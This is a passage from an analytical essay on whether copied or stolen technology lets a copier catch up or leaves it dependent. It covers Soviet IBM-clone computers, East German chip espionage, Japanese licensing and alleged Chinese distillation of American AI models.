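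Both explanations probably contain some truth. A copier that follows someone else's standard starts each generation late, and bad factories add to the delay. IBM delivered its first 360s in 1965, while the first ES-1020s reportedly reached customers in 1972. If the frontier grows by 20 percent a year, as in the earlier example, a copier seven years late is at about 25 percent of the frontier, and one only a year late is at 82 percent. The Soviet bloc accepted that it would always be somewhat behind in computer architecture when it chose IBM's standard, but its components, factories and planning made the gap much larger.

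The bloc built more than 15,000 ES computers, with production continuing into the 1990s. A senior Soviet planner had forecast 12,000 to 15,000 computers of that generation between 1971 and 1975 alone.

### Companies that made money from IBM's standard

Other companies adopted the same standard and competed successfully with IBM. Gene Amdahl, the chief architect of the System/360, left IBM in 1970 to start the best known of them. Its first computer, the 470V/6, went on sale in 1975. It was smaller than IBM's most powerful 370 of the time and ran IBM's software faster.

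This was possible because IBM's standard defined the instructions that programs could use and what each instruction should do, but not how the circuits carried them out. Amdahl's engineers could therefore do original work on chips and cooling without losing access to IBM's software. In the catch-up equation, the standard limited what m could achieve in the instructions but not in the hardware that ran them.

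Fujitsu, a Japanese computer maker, invested in Amdahl's company and manufactured much of its hardware. With government subsidies, Fujitsu and its rival Hitachi also developed their own IBM-compatible computers, the M series. Hitachi had previously built computers from designs by the American company RCA, which left the computer business in 1971. Hitachi continued to develop large computers after losing RCA's designs, which is good evidence that it did not depend on them.

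These companies had several advantages that the Soviet bloc lacked. They could make or buy chips about as good as IBM's. Their customers could get IBM's basic operating software legally, and at first IBM did not charge separately for it. The US government was also suing IBM for monopolising the computer market, which probably made IBM more cautious about hindering its competitors. And Amdahl himself had been the 360's chief architect, whereas Soviet engineers had to work out many of IBM's design choices from machines and documents.

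Competition also forced Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi to improve on the original, because few customers would buy an IBM-compatible computer from a newcomer unless it was faster or cheaper than IBM's. Users in the Soviet bloc had much less choice, and couldn't simply order an IBM 360 if the ES-1030 was slow or unreliable.

Even so, the compatible makers continued to depend on IBM's standard. In 1982 the FBI caught Hitachi employees trying to buy confidential documents about a new IBM computer, and Hitachi later pleaded guilty. Fujitsu had to pay IBM hundreds of millions of dollars after a dispute over operating software. When IBM changed its architecture again in 2000, Amdahl's company estimated that a compatible computer would cost $1 billion to develop, and left the market. By then Fujitsu had also used its mainframe skills to build supercomputers that competed with the best in the world.

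### Why managers prefer to copy

Crowding out can happen without any shared standard, because copying is usually cheaper than research, at least at first. Suppose a company can copy each new generation of a product for 10 million marks. Developing the first generation in-house would cost 16 million, but its engineers would learn enough to develop later ones for 8 million each. The two approaches cost the same over four generations, and research is cheaper after that. But a manager judged on the results of a single generation will still choose to copy.

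Copying also makes results easier to promise. A research team can't be sure what it will invent or when, but a team copying a foreign chip has a sample and a specification, and knows that the chip works. An official who approves the copy can set a target and check whether the team has met it. A team that matches last year's best foreign product looks successful, even though it may have learned little that will help it develop next year's. Developers who train AI models on the outputs of a rival's better model face a similar temptation to choose a goal they know is achievable.

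East German managers had further reasons to avoid novelty. Stokes's *Constructing Socialism* (2000) discusses a West German assessment from the late 1970s that attributed East Germany's poor record mainly to its companies' reluctance to accept innovations. Another study Stokes cites found that the system discouraged new products and favoured projects that made existing ones easier to manufacture. Companies sometimes objected. In 1962 the optical instrument maker Carl Zeiss Jena complained that the demands of central planning kept it from developing the data-processing technology its instruments needed, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *How East Germany lost the battle for technology*.

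So East German research had problems that espionage did not cause. But a manager who already had little to gain from developing a new product would have found stolen designs especially attractive.

### The East German chip programme

By the late 1970s East Germany's leaders believed that microelectronics could revive their ageing industry. The country was deep in debt, and Western export controls barred it from legally buying the most advanced equipment. According to *Out of Sight* (Zatlin, 2008), the leaders concluded that espionage was the most effective way to modernise. The paper follows the career of Gerhardt Ronneberger, an engineer who ran a state trading company for electronics and secretly worked for the Stasi.

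In 1985 Ronneberger and a colleague negotiated with a South Korean company for about 50,000 memory chips. The Koreans asked about half what the chips cost to make in East Germany, and agreed to print an East German manufacturer's name on them. The colleague blurted out that the main purpose was to "save face before the Politburo", East Germany's ruling committee. Ronneberger reported him for revealing this to foreigners.

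The same year, Ronneberger paid Toshiba 25 million West German marks for the equipment and know-how to make 256-kilobit memory chips. Two years later, when Toshiba was in trouble for other sales to the Soviet bloc, it offered to return 95 percent of the money if the East Germans destroyed all evidence of the deal. Ronneberger copied the chip templates, then broke the copies and dissolved them in acid while Toshiba's representatives watched, and East Germany kept the originals.

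The espionage was a great success, but East German factories had trouble using what he had obtained. They struggled to create the extremely clean rooms that chip production needs, and shortages elsewhere in the planned economy delayed mass production. Each 256-kilobit chip cost more than 566 East German marks to make, even without counting hidden subsidies, while comparable chips in Western Europe sold for the equivalent of 18 to 54 marks. The government charged East German manufacturers only 17 marks per chip, which shielded them from the real cost.

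East Germany was also slow to make more complex chips. It began mass-producing 16-bit microprocessors about seven and a half years after the United States introduced them. Zatlin argues that manufacturers have to master one generation of chips before they can make the next, even with a stolen design.

The most ambitious target was a one-megabit chip, with four times the capacity of Toshiba's. Macrakis (2009), in *Science and the Stasi*, compares the Stasi's technology section to a secret mail-order business, where scientists and managers requested Western items and spies tried to get them. Wolfgang Biermann, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, ordered samples of the one-megabit chip and documents about it.

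In 1986 Erich Honecker, the country's leader, demanded that East Germany be able to make the chip itself. A year early, the head of the Stasi's technology section presented him with a dummy from the West as the finished chip, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's review of another book by Macrakis. The dummy and the relabelled Korean chips added nothing to what East German engineers could do, but they let officials report that they had met their targets.

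East Germany spent some 14 billion West German marks on microelectronics in all. Copying crowded out other research without reducing spending on chips. The engineers and money that went into matching foreign chips were not available for research in which East Germany might have had a better chance. Across all industries, East German patenting fell after stolen information arrived.

Copying also became much harder and more expensive as the technology advanced. In a 2017 interview with *Science* magazine, excerpted by OODA Loop, Macrakis said that trying to make a one-megabit chip required vastly more spying and smuggled equipment than earlier projects. She thought years of easy access to secrets had by then discouraged investment in research. Smugglers' customers also paid 30 to 80 percent more than the normal price for embargoed goods. A country that has neglected its own research is poorly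 placed to stop copying when copying becomes more expensive.

### Did secrecy make it worse?

In *Seduced by Secrets*, Macrakis believes that East Germany stayed dependent partly because of how it got its technology. She argues that countries succeed with stolen ideas when they build them into their own research and development, but that East Germany relied more on spies with each delivery of smuggled documents. She adds that the Stasi became so absorbed in running agents and catching enemy spies that it lost sight of its original goals.

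Secrecy can interfere with research. Scientists find mistakes by sharing results and asking each other questions, which is difficult if they can't say where a design came from. Engineers with a stolen blueprint usually can't call the company that designed it for help, as licensed engineers can. Even one conversation could make a large difference to scientists building a TEA laser, for example.

The Stasi's suspicions also disrupted the supply of embargoed technology. Zatlin describes a Western businessman who began supplying embargoed computer parts quickly and reliably. Ronneberger's supervisor decided that the deliveries were going too smoothly and the man must be a spy. The Stasi set traps for him for a year and found no evidence against him. It treated the lack of evidence as a further reason for suspicion and stopped Ronneberger from dealing with him. In 1981 Stasi analysts wrote a report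 on how economic policy was ruining East German industry. The head of the Stasi had it destroyed and made the analysts apologise.

Suppliers could also take advantage of a customer who had to buy in secret. Western intelligence agencies put a self-destruct device in an American chip-making machine that a smuggler sent to East Germany through Indonesia. Macrakis writes that the machine arrived in December 1989 and blew up at about the time the country collapsed.

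But secrecy does not always prevent innovation. *Secret Innovation* (Joseph and Poznansky, 2024) notes that small, secretive teams in national security agencies conceived satellites and the internet. Members of such a team can still speak freely to one another. Secrecy was more of a problem for the Stasi's customers because it separated them from the people who had developed the technology.

Macrakis's strongest statement is also too broad. Harvard Magazine's *The Seductions of Snooping* quotes her as writing that science based on pirated and cloned technology "can never be a leader". But American cotton mills started with British designs obtained against British law and went on to invent a better way of spinning. Her more careful 2009 essay says that leadership is extremely difficult for a country that relies on copied technology, especially in a fast-moving field such as computing, and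 that parts of Japan's electronics industry were far better than East Germany at turning secret information into products.

No one has yet separated the effects of espionage on East German chip making from those of central planning and the embargo. According to Georgia Tech's *Cold War Espionage Paid Off* (2017), Macrakis welcomed the statistical study of the Stasi's records as confirming her own work, but said that researchers still needed to examine how individual companies had used the stolen technology. Planning can't be the whole explanation, since, as Stokes points out, East Germany did well in laser technology and space optics under the same system.

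The chip programme may also have built more skill than one would guess from its products. After reunification, the area around Dresden became one of Europe's main centres of microelectronics. This industry grew out of the remains of the East German one, though it needed a lot of Western technology. If the programme trained people who could use that technology, some of its benefit came only after East Germany had ceased to exist.

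### When copying leads to more research

Japan imported a great deal of foreign technology after the Second World War, mostly under licence, and its companies did more research as they imported it. In 1953 a small company that later became Sony agreed to pay Western Electric, an American manufacturer, $25,000 to license its transistor patents. The licence covered the patents, but the company's engineers had to learn production largely by themselves. One of them, Kazuo Iwama, visited American factories and sent home letters describing what he saw.

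The company wanted to make radios, but the available transistors were too slow. Its engineers added more phosphorus to the semiconductor, which produced better transistors but also some puzzling results. Those results led the company's physicist Leo Esaki to investigate how electrons behave in heavily treated material. In 1957 he discovered that they could pass through a barrier that should stop them according to classical physics, and he later shared a Nobel Prize for the work. The licence had given the company's researchers a new problem to work on rather than replacing their research.

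The Japanese government helped Japanese companies obtain foreign technology on good terms. It controlled access to foreign currency, so it could hold up licences it considered too expensive. It also restricted foreign companies that wanted to operate in Japan. In 1960 it agreed to let IBM manufacture there after IBM promised to license its patents to Japanese competitors. Fujitsu and Hitachi were among those that benefited. They still had to compete with IBM and each other, so a licence alone would not keep them in business.

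Hu, Jefferson and Qian (2005), in *R&D and Technology Transfer*, tested the relationship between imported technology and research with data on large and medium-sized Chinese companies in the second half of the 1990s. In much simplified notation, their question was about the size of γ in

Y = αR + βT + γRT

where Y is the company's productivity, R is its own research and T is the technology it buys. Another unit of bought technology raises productivity by β + γR. If γ is positive, technology is worth more to companies that do more research, and economists call the two complements. If γ is negative, they are substitutes.

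The study found that bought technology and a company's own research were complements, whether the technology came from abroad or from elsewhere in China. This agrees with Cohen and Levinthal's argument that companies need research of their own to understand other people's. But companies that do a lot of research may also have better managers, who would make better use of new machinery anyway. The study also found that bought technology did not help companies produce patentable inventions, which came only from their own research.

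These results are consistent with the fall in East German patenting. The Chinese study measured how much bought technology was worth to companies with different amounts of research, while the East German study measured what happened to research when stolen information arrived. In the equation, another unit of research is worth α + γT, so if γ is positive, a company that gets more outside technology has a reason to do more research. But it will do so only if its managers benefit from higher productivity. An East German manager who had to meet a production target could reasonably use a stolen design instead of doing the research.

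The type of technology also affects whether copiers stay dependent. A stolen document that solves a problem engineers were already working on makes that part of their research unnecessary, while a transistor licence that raises new questions gives them more research to do. Managers can also discourage research by asking a team to match the foreign product, or encourage it by asking for something that sells better.

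The cases suggest that copying tends to support research when buyers can refuse an inferior copy, when the copier keeps the profits from improving it, and when its factories can make the improved version. Sony, Fujitsu and Hitachi met all three conditions, while the Soviet computer makers and the East German chip industry met none of them reliably. With so few cases, it is hard to tell which condition matters most, and Japan differed from the Soviet bloc in many other ways. For example, it could buy technology openly from the United States, which led the field and was eager to have a prosperous ally in Asia.

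## Do the five factors explain the cases when taken together?

Each case so far has mainly illustrated one factor, but comparing the cases on all five helps to avoid crediting a single factor with the whole result. For example, IBM's standard alone does not explain why the Soviet computer industry stayed dependent, because Amdahl and Fujitsu adopted the same standard and did well.

India stopped granting patents on medicines under a 1970 law, which gave rise to a powerful generic drug industry, according to WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. *Technological learning and the evolution of the Indian pharmaceutical and biopharmaceutical sectors* (Srinivas, 2004) describes firms that did little research and copied patented drugs, which was legal if they found a new way to make them, though some had begun to discover drugs of their own. Chinese fighters flew for years on imported Russian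 engines while China developed its own engine, the WS-10, partly by reverse engineering Russian technology, according to *Powering Proliferation* (Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues).

| Case | Absorptive capacity | Speed of the frontier | Tacit knowledge | Lock-in | Crowding out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early US textiles | Good | Moderate | Came with British migrants | Weak | Little | Compounded; led in ring spinning |
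| Meiji Japan | Low, then built up by the state | Mattered little, as most methods were old | Came from foreign instructors and study abroad | Weak | Little | Absorbed technology much faster; no clear lead by 1910 |
| Soviet bomb | Strong in physics, weaker in production | Fast, but a threshold mattered more | Missing, then rebuilt by experiment | Weak | Little | Probably compounded |
| Tu-4 bomber | Strong designers, weaker suppliers | Fast | Missing, then rebuilt by making the parts | Weak | Brief | Aircraft soon obsolete; skills probably compounded |
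| ES EVM computers | Good designers, weak factories | Fast | Largely missing | Strong | Strong | Dependent |
| East German chips | Trained engineers, weak factories | Fast | Partly bought, largely missing | Weak | Strong | Dependent |
| IBM-compatible mainframes | Strong | Fast | Came partly from IBM's former chief architect | Strong | Little | Compounded in hardware; dependent on IBM's standard |
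| Indian generic drugs | Good enough to find new processes | Mattered little, as old drugs still work | Firms worked out their own processes | Weak | Some | Mixed |
| Chinese fighters with foreign engines | Low for decades, then rising | Moderate | Missing for decades | Unclear | Some | Dependent in 2011, less so by 2026 |

These entries are judgements, and anyone filling in such a table already knows how each case turned out. "Little" crowding out means only that there is no clear sign that copying reduced the copier's own research.

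### Which factor best separates compounding from dependence?

Of the five factors, crowding out best explains the cases. It was strong in the two clearest cases of dependence, the ES computers and the East German chips, and weak or brief in the five cases where the copier's own abilities clearly or probably improved. For example, Stalin cancelled Tupolev's own bomber in favour of the Tu-4, but Tupolev's bureau was soon designing original aircraft again.

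Crowding out is also nearly the same as the outcome it is supposed to explain, because a copier that has given up its own research can do little except copy again. It is therefore a useful explanation only if someone has measured research separately from the outcome. Glitz and Meyersson did this with patents, but for East German industry as a whole, not chips alone. For the ES computers, the only evidence is the judgements of designers and historians.

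A less circular explanation might be that the successful copiers, like Sony and Fujitsu, could not get by with an inferior copy. American mills had to sell their cloth, and the Soviet bomb had to explode. This would explain why two Soviet military projects went well in an economy where civilian computing did not. But it is an explanation after the fact, and it fits the ES computers only loosely, since their users could see that the machines were poor but had few alternatives.

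The other factors separate the cases less well. Lock-in was strong for both the ES computers and the IBM-compatible mainframes, and weak for East German chips. The frontier moved fast in some cases where the copied technology compounded and in some where it did not. Japan began with low absorptive capacity and built it up, while East Germany had many trained engineers and still failed to catch up in chips. Missing know-how slowed the Soviet bomb and the Tu-4, but Soviet engineers recovered much of it by repeating the original work.

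Some factors do more harm in combination. A copier without know-how takes longer to get a copy working, and the same delay leaves it further behind when the frontier is moving fast. In both clearly dependent cases, the frontier moved fast and the copier had missing know-how and weak factories. Managers then had a reason to start copying the next foreign model instead of doing research, and that choice would also lower m.

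The Soviet military projects don't fit this pattern well. Like the ES engineers, the bomb and Tu-4 teams faced a fast-moving frontier and had no one from the original project to teach them. The IBM-compatible makers don't fit well either, because they compounded in one part of the technology and stayed dependent in another.

### How much can nine cases show?

Five factors that can each be strong or weak make 32 combinations, and nine cases can cover at most nine of them. A factor could also separate the outcomes by luck. Seven of the cases have fairly clear outcomes, and two of those seven ended in dependence. If an irrelevant factor happened to be strong in exactly two of the seven, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of picking out the two dependent ones. With five such factors, all independent of one another, the chance that at least one would do so is

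1 − (20/21)^5 ≈ 22 percent

The real risk is probably higher, because people who know the outcome tend to find the factors they expect.

The two dependent cases are also closely related. East Germany helped to build the ES computers, and both programmes operated under central planning and a Western embargo. Successful copiers also influence each other. Juhász and colleagues describe how policymakers in postwar Korea and China who had studied in Japan adopted policies like Japan's to make technical knowledge available in the local language. Cheung and colleagues add that Japanese, South Korean and Soviet experience has strongly influenced China's strategy. So several successes in East Asia would not be independent tests of the theory.

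Central planning is a rival explanation for the failures, but only a partial one, since the bomb and the Tu-4 also came from a planned economy. Those two projects had priority for money, people and factories, which might explain their success better than any of the five factors. China gave aviation much lower priority than nuclear weapons and missiles. According to Cheung and colleagues, its spending on one of its main jet engines over 20 years was about 5 percent of what a comparable Western programme would have cost. But money alone was not enough, since East Germany's chip programme failed despite heavy spending.

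Comparisons within one economy avoid much of this problem. The Chinese steel plants that Giorcelli and Li studied all operated under the same planners, yet those with Soviet training came to outperform those that received only machinery.

It is also hard to tell the factors apart. British immigrants made up about half the managers and machine-makers in American textiles before 1830, according to lecture notes from Clemson University. They brought tacit knowledge and also gave American mills the capacity to understand later British inventions. Lock-in can cause crowding out, as when Soviet planners gave up on a domestic standard for general-purpose computers. A copier that lets its research lapse gradually loses absorptive capacity. The table therefore contains far fewer than five independent pieces of evidence about each case.

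### Which copies come to light?

A country that steals a technology once and then improves on it may never be caught, while one that has to keep stealing risks exposure each time. If each theft has an independent 10 percent chance of exposure, a country that steals ten times has a 65 percent chance of being caught at least once. Known cases would then heavily overrepresent countries that depended on repeated theft. Even when a theft is known, it may be unclear how much it helped. Cheung and colleagues say that the value of espionage to China's defence industry is hard to gauge because so little about it is public.

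Historians' interest in success can create the opposite bias. Samuel Slater's mill is famous because it worked. The National Park Service's *Lowell, Story of an Industrial City* mentions that a number of earlier attempts to set up American textile factories failed, but it names none of them. If people forget the copies that didn't start an industry, copying will look more productive than it was.

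No one knows which of these biases is larger, so we can't use these cases to estimate what share of stolen technology compounds. They can still help explain how compounding happens.

### When should one stop counting?

Someone who studied Japan only up to 1883 would probably have concluded that its modernisation had failed. The Meiji government had been in power for 15 years, but income per person had grown by only 0.6 percent a year since 1870, and the surge in manufactured exports had not yet begun.

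Assessments of Chinese engines have also changed. Cheung (2011) wrote that China had not yet begun serial production of the WS-10 and had to import Russian engines. Holderness and colleagues later put China's historical lag behind Western engines at roughly 30 years. According to Newdick's *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* (2026), a version of the WS-10 was the main engine in China's production J-20 stealth fighters by December 2026, although it was unclear how many had the more powerful engine meant to succeed it.

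The catch-up equation helps explain why early verdicts are unreliable. Two copiers might both be at half the level of a frontier that grows by 8 percent a year. One is a good imitator, with a p of 10 percent and an m of 1 percent. The other is a good researcher, with a p of 4 percent and an m of 7 percent. Both would then grow by m + p(1/a − 1), or 11 percent a year.

| | Good imitator | Good researcher |
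|---|---|---|
| Level relative to the frontier after 5 years | 55% | 57% |
| After 20 years | 59% | 69% |
| In the long run | 59% | 80% |
| Growth per year if there is nothing left to copy from | 1% | 7% |

Errors in the productivity data could easily hide the difference after five years, whereas a cut-off like China's in 1960 would expose it.

A case doesn't always look more successful when it is judged later. Amdahl's company looked like a lasting success in the 1970s but left the IBM-compatible market in 2000. That exit doesn't mean its engineers never learned to improve on IBM's machines, so a fair comparison has to state both the date and the ability being judged.

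### Which general claims survive?

The best-supported claim is that copiers learn more when experienced people teach them, since both the steel plants and these nine cases support it. Studies of company and industry data also support the claim that a copier's own research helps it use outside technology. When the frontier moves faster, the relative gain from a single theft fades sooner, unless the theft also changes how the copier learns or does research. Lock-in seems mainly to limit which parts of a technology a copier can improve, rather than whether it can improve anything.

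The five factors describe tendencies that depend on conditions. They don't support a law that copiers never lead, and the United States is a counterexample to any such law. It was a minor producer of cotton textiles at the start of the nineteenth century. By mid-century it was the second largest in the world, and the economist Joshua Rosenbloom describes Americans as the leading innovators in ring spinning.

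The weaker claim that copiers rarely lead is probably true but not very informative. Only a few countries lead in any technology at a given time, so most countries that don't copy also fail to lead. To show that copying is the reason copiers fail to lead, researchers would need to compare them with similar countries that copied less.

There is also too little evidence for a general rule that copying gets harder as technology gets more complex. *Why China has not Caught up yet* contrasts China's difficulties in matching American fighters with Germany's success, about a century earlier, in building a battleship comparable to the British *Dreadnought*. Weapons became far more complex over that century, but the two countries and their economies were also very different. Complexity may well explain part of the difference in outcomes, but we can't tell how much from these two cases.

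### The assumption that people do the learning

All five factors are based on the assumption that the copied thing is inert and that people have to do the learning. Absorptive capacity depends on what the copier's engineers can understand. Tacit knowledge is a problem because those engineers have not worked with anyone who has it. Crowding out happens because engineers who spend a year copying a chip can't spend that year designing one. Lock-in is hard to escape partly because people have to retrain and rewrite their programs. The speed of the frontier depends on how quickly other people make discoveries.

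An inert copy can therefore raise m or p only through the people who use or study it. For example, Tupolev's engineers had to work out for themselves which alloys were in the B-29 on the ground near Vladivostok.

Some copied technologies, unlike a bomber, can help make their successors. A machinist can use a copied lathe to make parts for a better lathe, and an engineer can use a copied computer to design the next one. Such tools can raise m a little even if no one understands how they work, because each engineer gets more done. But engineers still have to decide what to build and work out why it fails, which a stolen AI system might be able to do for them.

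## What has copying done for AI developers so far?

The second *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so researchers have to use other kinds of copying to infer what stolen weights would be worth.

Helen Toner, who runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, described three other thefts of AI secrets in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging channels and took details of how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of taking confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies. None of these thefts left a public record like the Stasi's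 log, so it is hard to say what anyone gained from them.

There is much more evidence about two other kinds of copying. One is distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. The other is building on open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions or tasks to a strong model, called the teacher. The developer keeps the best answers and trains a weaker model, the student, to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into smaller ones that are faster and cheaper to run. Distillation becomes contentious when a competitor does it in violation of the teacher's terms of service.

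AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes an early Chinese example of copying. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used another OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual training examples to improve a model from Alibaba.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that besides answering questions, a teacher model can write out its reasoning step by step, remove errors from training data, or mark the student's work. Marking is useful in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, so a student trained this way might in principle do better than its teacher at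 some tasks.

Distillation partly gets round the problem of tacit knowledge, because enough examples can transfer a skill that no one could put into written instructions. But it transfers only the teacher model's skills, not its developers' knowledge of how to train it. Toner points out that distillation can replace only part of the training process.

### What American companies and agencies allege

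Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil the company's Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot AI and 150,000 by DeepSeek. The three mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and use of software tools.

Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still going on. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This looks like dependence on copying, but a company with strong research of its own would also want to copy the best available model.

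The alleged copying then grew. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, according to a news report carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. That is about nine times the February total for all three companies.

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said that distillation was the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They also said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a lot of data from Claude Fable 5, a leading American model.

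The agencies say they based their conclusion about strategy on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That is weak evidence, because the volume of copied material can be a poor guide to its value, as it was for the Stasi.

The account of DeepSeek is also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but copying GPT-5 can't explain the original R1, which surprised the industry by coming close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. DeepSeek also accounted for only about 1 percent of the exchanges that Anthropic reported in February, though it may have used other companies' models more.

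### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Toner took a similar view in April. She thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but she considered several other factors at least as important, including the originality of Chinese scientists and other ways of obtaining American secrets. She wrote before the September advisory and relied on public information. The agencies may know more, but the advisory contains no estimate of how good the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

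The Chinese government rejects the accusations. In July 2026, after American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, the Commerce Ministry replied in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It said that the Americans had no evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that a whole model came from distillation. But a developer that can switch which model it distills within a day could still use a new American model in the last stages of training.

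The ministry responded to the September advisory by calling distillation a normal technical and commercial issue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reported that a foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to self-reliance. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's February claims when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

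All these parties have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips, while the Chinese government wants to avoid sanctions.

Independent researchers would find it difficult to measure how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. CNAS explains that they would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. They don't have the model or the data, and training runs at that scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closest to American ones in programming and science. Those may be the easiest skills to distil, but a developer with limited resources might also choose to work on them first.

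CNAS argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't distil on this scale unless it helped them. That is persuasive evidence of some benefit, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. A company might find distillation worthwhile whether it saved a month of work or a year.

### Can copying make up for a tenfold gap in compute?

Chinese developers have much less compute than their American rivals. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.AI) combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers three ways to make up for a gap that large.

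A company with little compute could make discoveries faster than its rivals, which would give it a higher m in the catch-up equation. Epoch AI considers this the only one of the three routes that could directly take a company past the frontier. Having little compute might help a little, because a company risks less when it tries an unusual method in a small training run. But testing new methods also takes a lot of compute, and some of the best methods save more of it at larger scales. The richest companies also pay researchers more. Epoch AI therefore expects those companies to innovate faster, if anything.

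Companies can also work out their rivals' methods from public hints, or hire people who know them. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its announcement. The team's version scored 80 percent on one measure of accuracy, against 90 percent for the original. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But leading companies can learn from their rivals in the same way, especially when those rivals publish their work. And even a company that understood a new method at once might need three months to train a model with it, while the best models kept improving.

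Epoch AI thinks distillation is the most promising of the three. It raises p, the speed of absorption. The best public data comes from DeepSeek, which distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The table gives their scores on AIME (problems from an American mathematics competition), MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Size is the number of weights, in billions, that a model uses at each step.

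| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Every student model scored below its teacher. The smallest kept 86 percent of R1's score on MATH but only 36 percent on AIME, so a distilled model can look much closer to its teacher on an easy test than on a hard one.

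The compute saved also depends on the test. Epoch AI estimates that an undistilled model would need several times as much initial training to match distilled models on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch gives more weight to comparisons across many skills. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much data. Distillation was one of several techniques behind that result, so it can't have cut the compute needed by more than a factor of six in that case. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56 percent of the time.

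From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI guesses that distillation helps a company as much as multiplying its compute by several times, but less than ten. If the multiple were four, for example, a tenfold compute gap would shrink to the equivalent of a 2.5-fold gap, which would help the company a lot but still leave it behind.

A shortage of copied data is unlikely to hold Chinese companies back. DeepSeek distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion. A bigger obstacle is that a model usually needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many settings, and companies that distill have to run most of that training themselves. American companies could also stop offering their best models to the public, which would leave distillers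 with weaker models to copy.

### Has copying crowded out Chinese research?

East German patenting fell when stolen information arrived. No one has done a comparable study of Chinese AI companies, but there are some signs of what they spend their effort on.

Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu were spending much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A company that only copied would have little reason to do this, so they have not given up research. But some of the experiments may have tested how best to use copied material. Copying could also have reduced their research without ending it, because we can't tell from the figures whether they would have done more if they had been unable to copy.

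Chinese companies have also published original methods. Two of the best known, both from DeepSeek, are MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. GRPO scores several of the model's answers to the same question against one another, so developers don't need to train a second model to estimate how well the first should do. DeepSeek published both methods in the first half of 2024, and American companies could use them too.

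These methods are good evidence that DeepSeek had absorptive capacity. They are weaker evidence that distillation did not harm the company's research, because the American agencies trace its distillation campaign back only to late 2024. A test for crowding out would compare DeepSeek's research before and after that date.

Copying may have crowded out the production of training data, if it has crowded out anything. American AI companies buy a lot of expert-written data and reinforcement learning problems from specialised suppliers. China's equivalent industry is less developed, and CNAS suggests that Chinese developers may be relying on American models instead. This is plausible because distilled answers are a direct substitute for expert-written ones. But Chinese companies might also produce this data in-house.

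The Shanghai team that distilled o1 warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese companies must stop relying on shortcuts.

Copying could also support research. Each answer a Chinese developer gets from an American model saves compute that the developer can use for experiments. The American agencies say that MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and improve its own software. If so, Claude did some of the work of MiniMax's engineers as well as supplying material to copy.

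### Did anyone reach the frontier by building on open weights?

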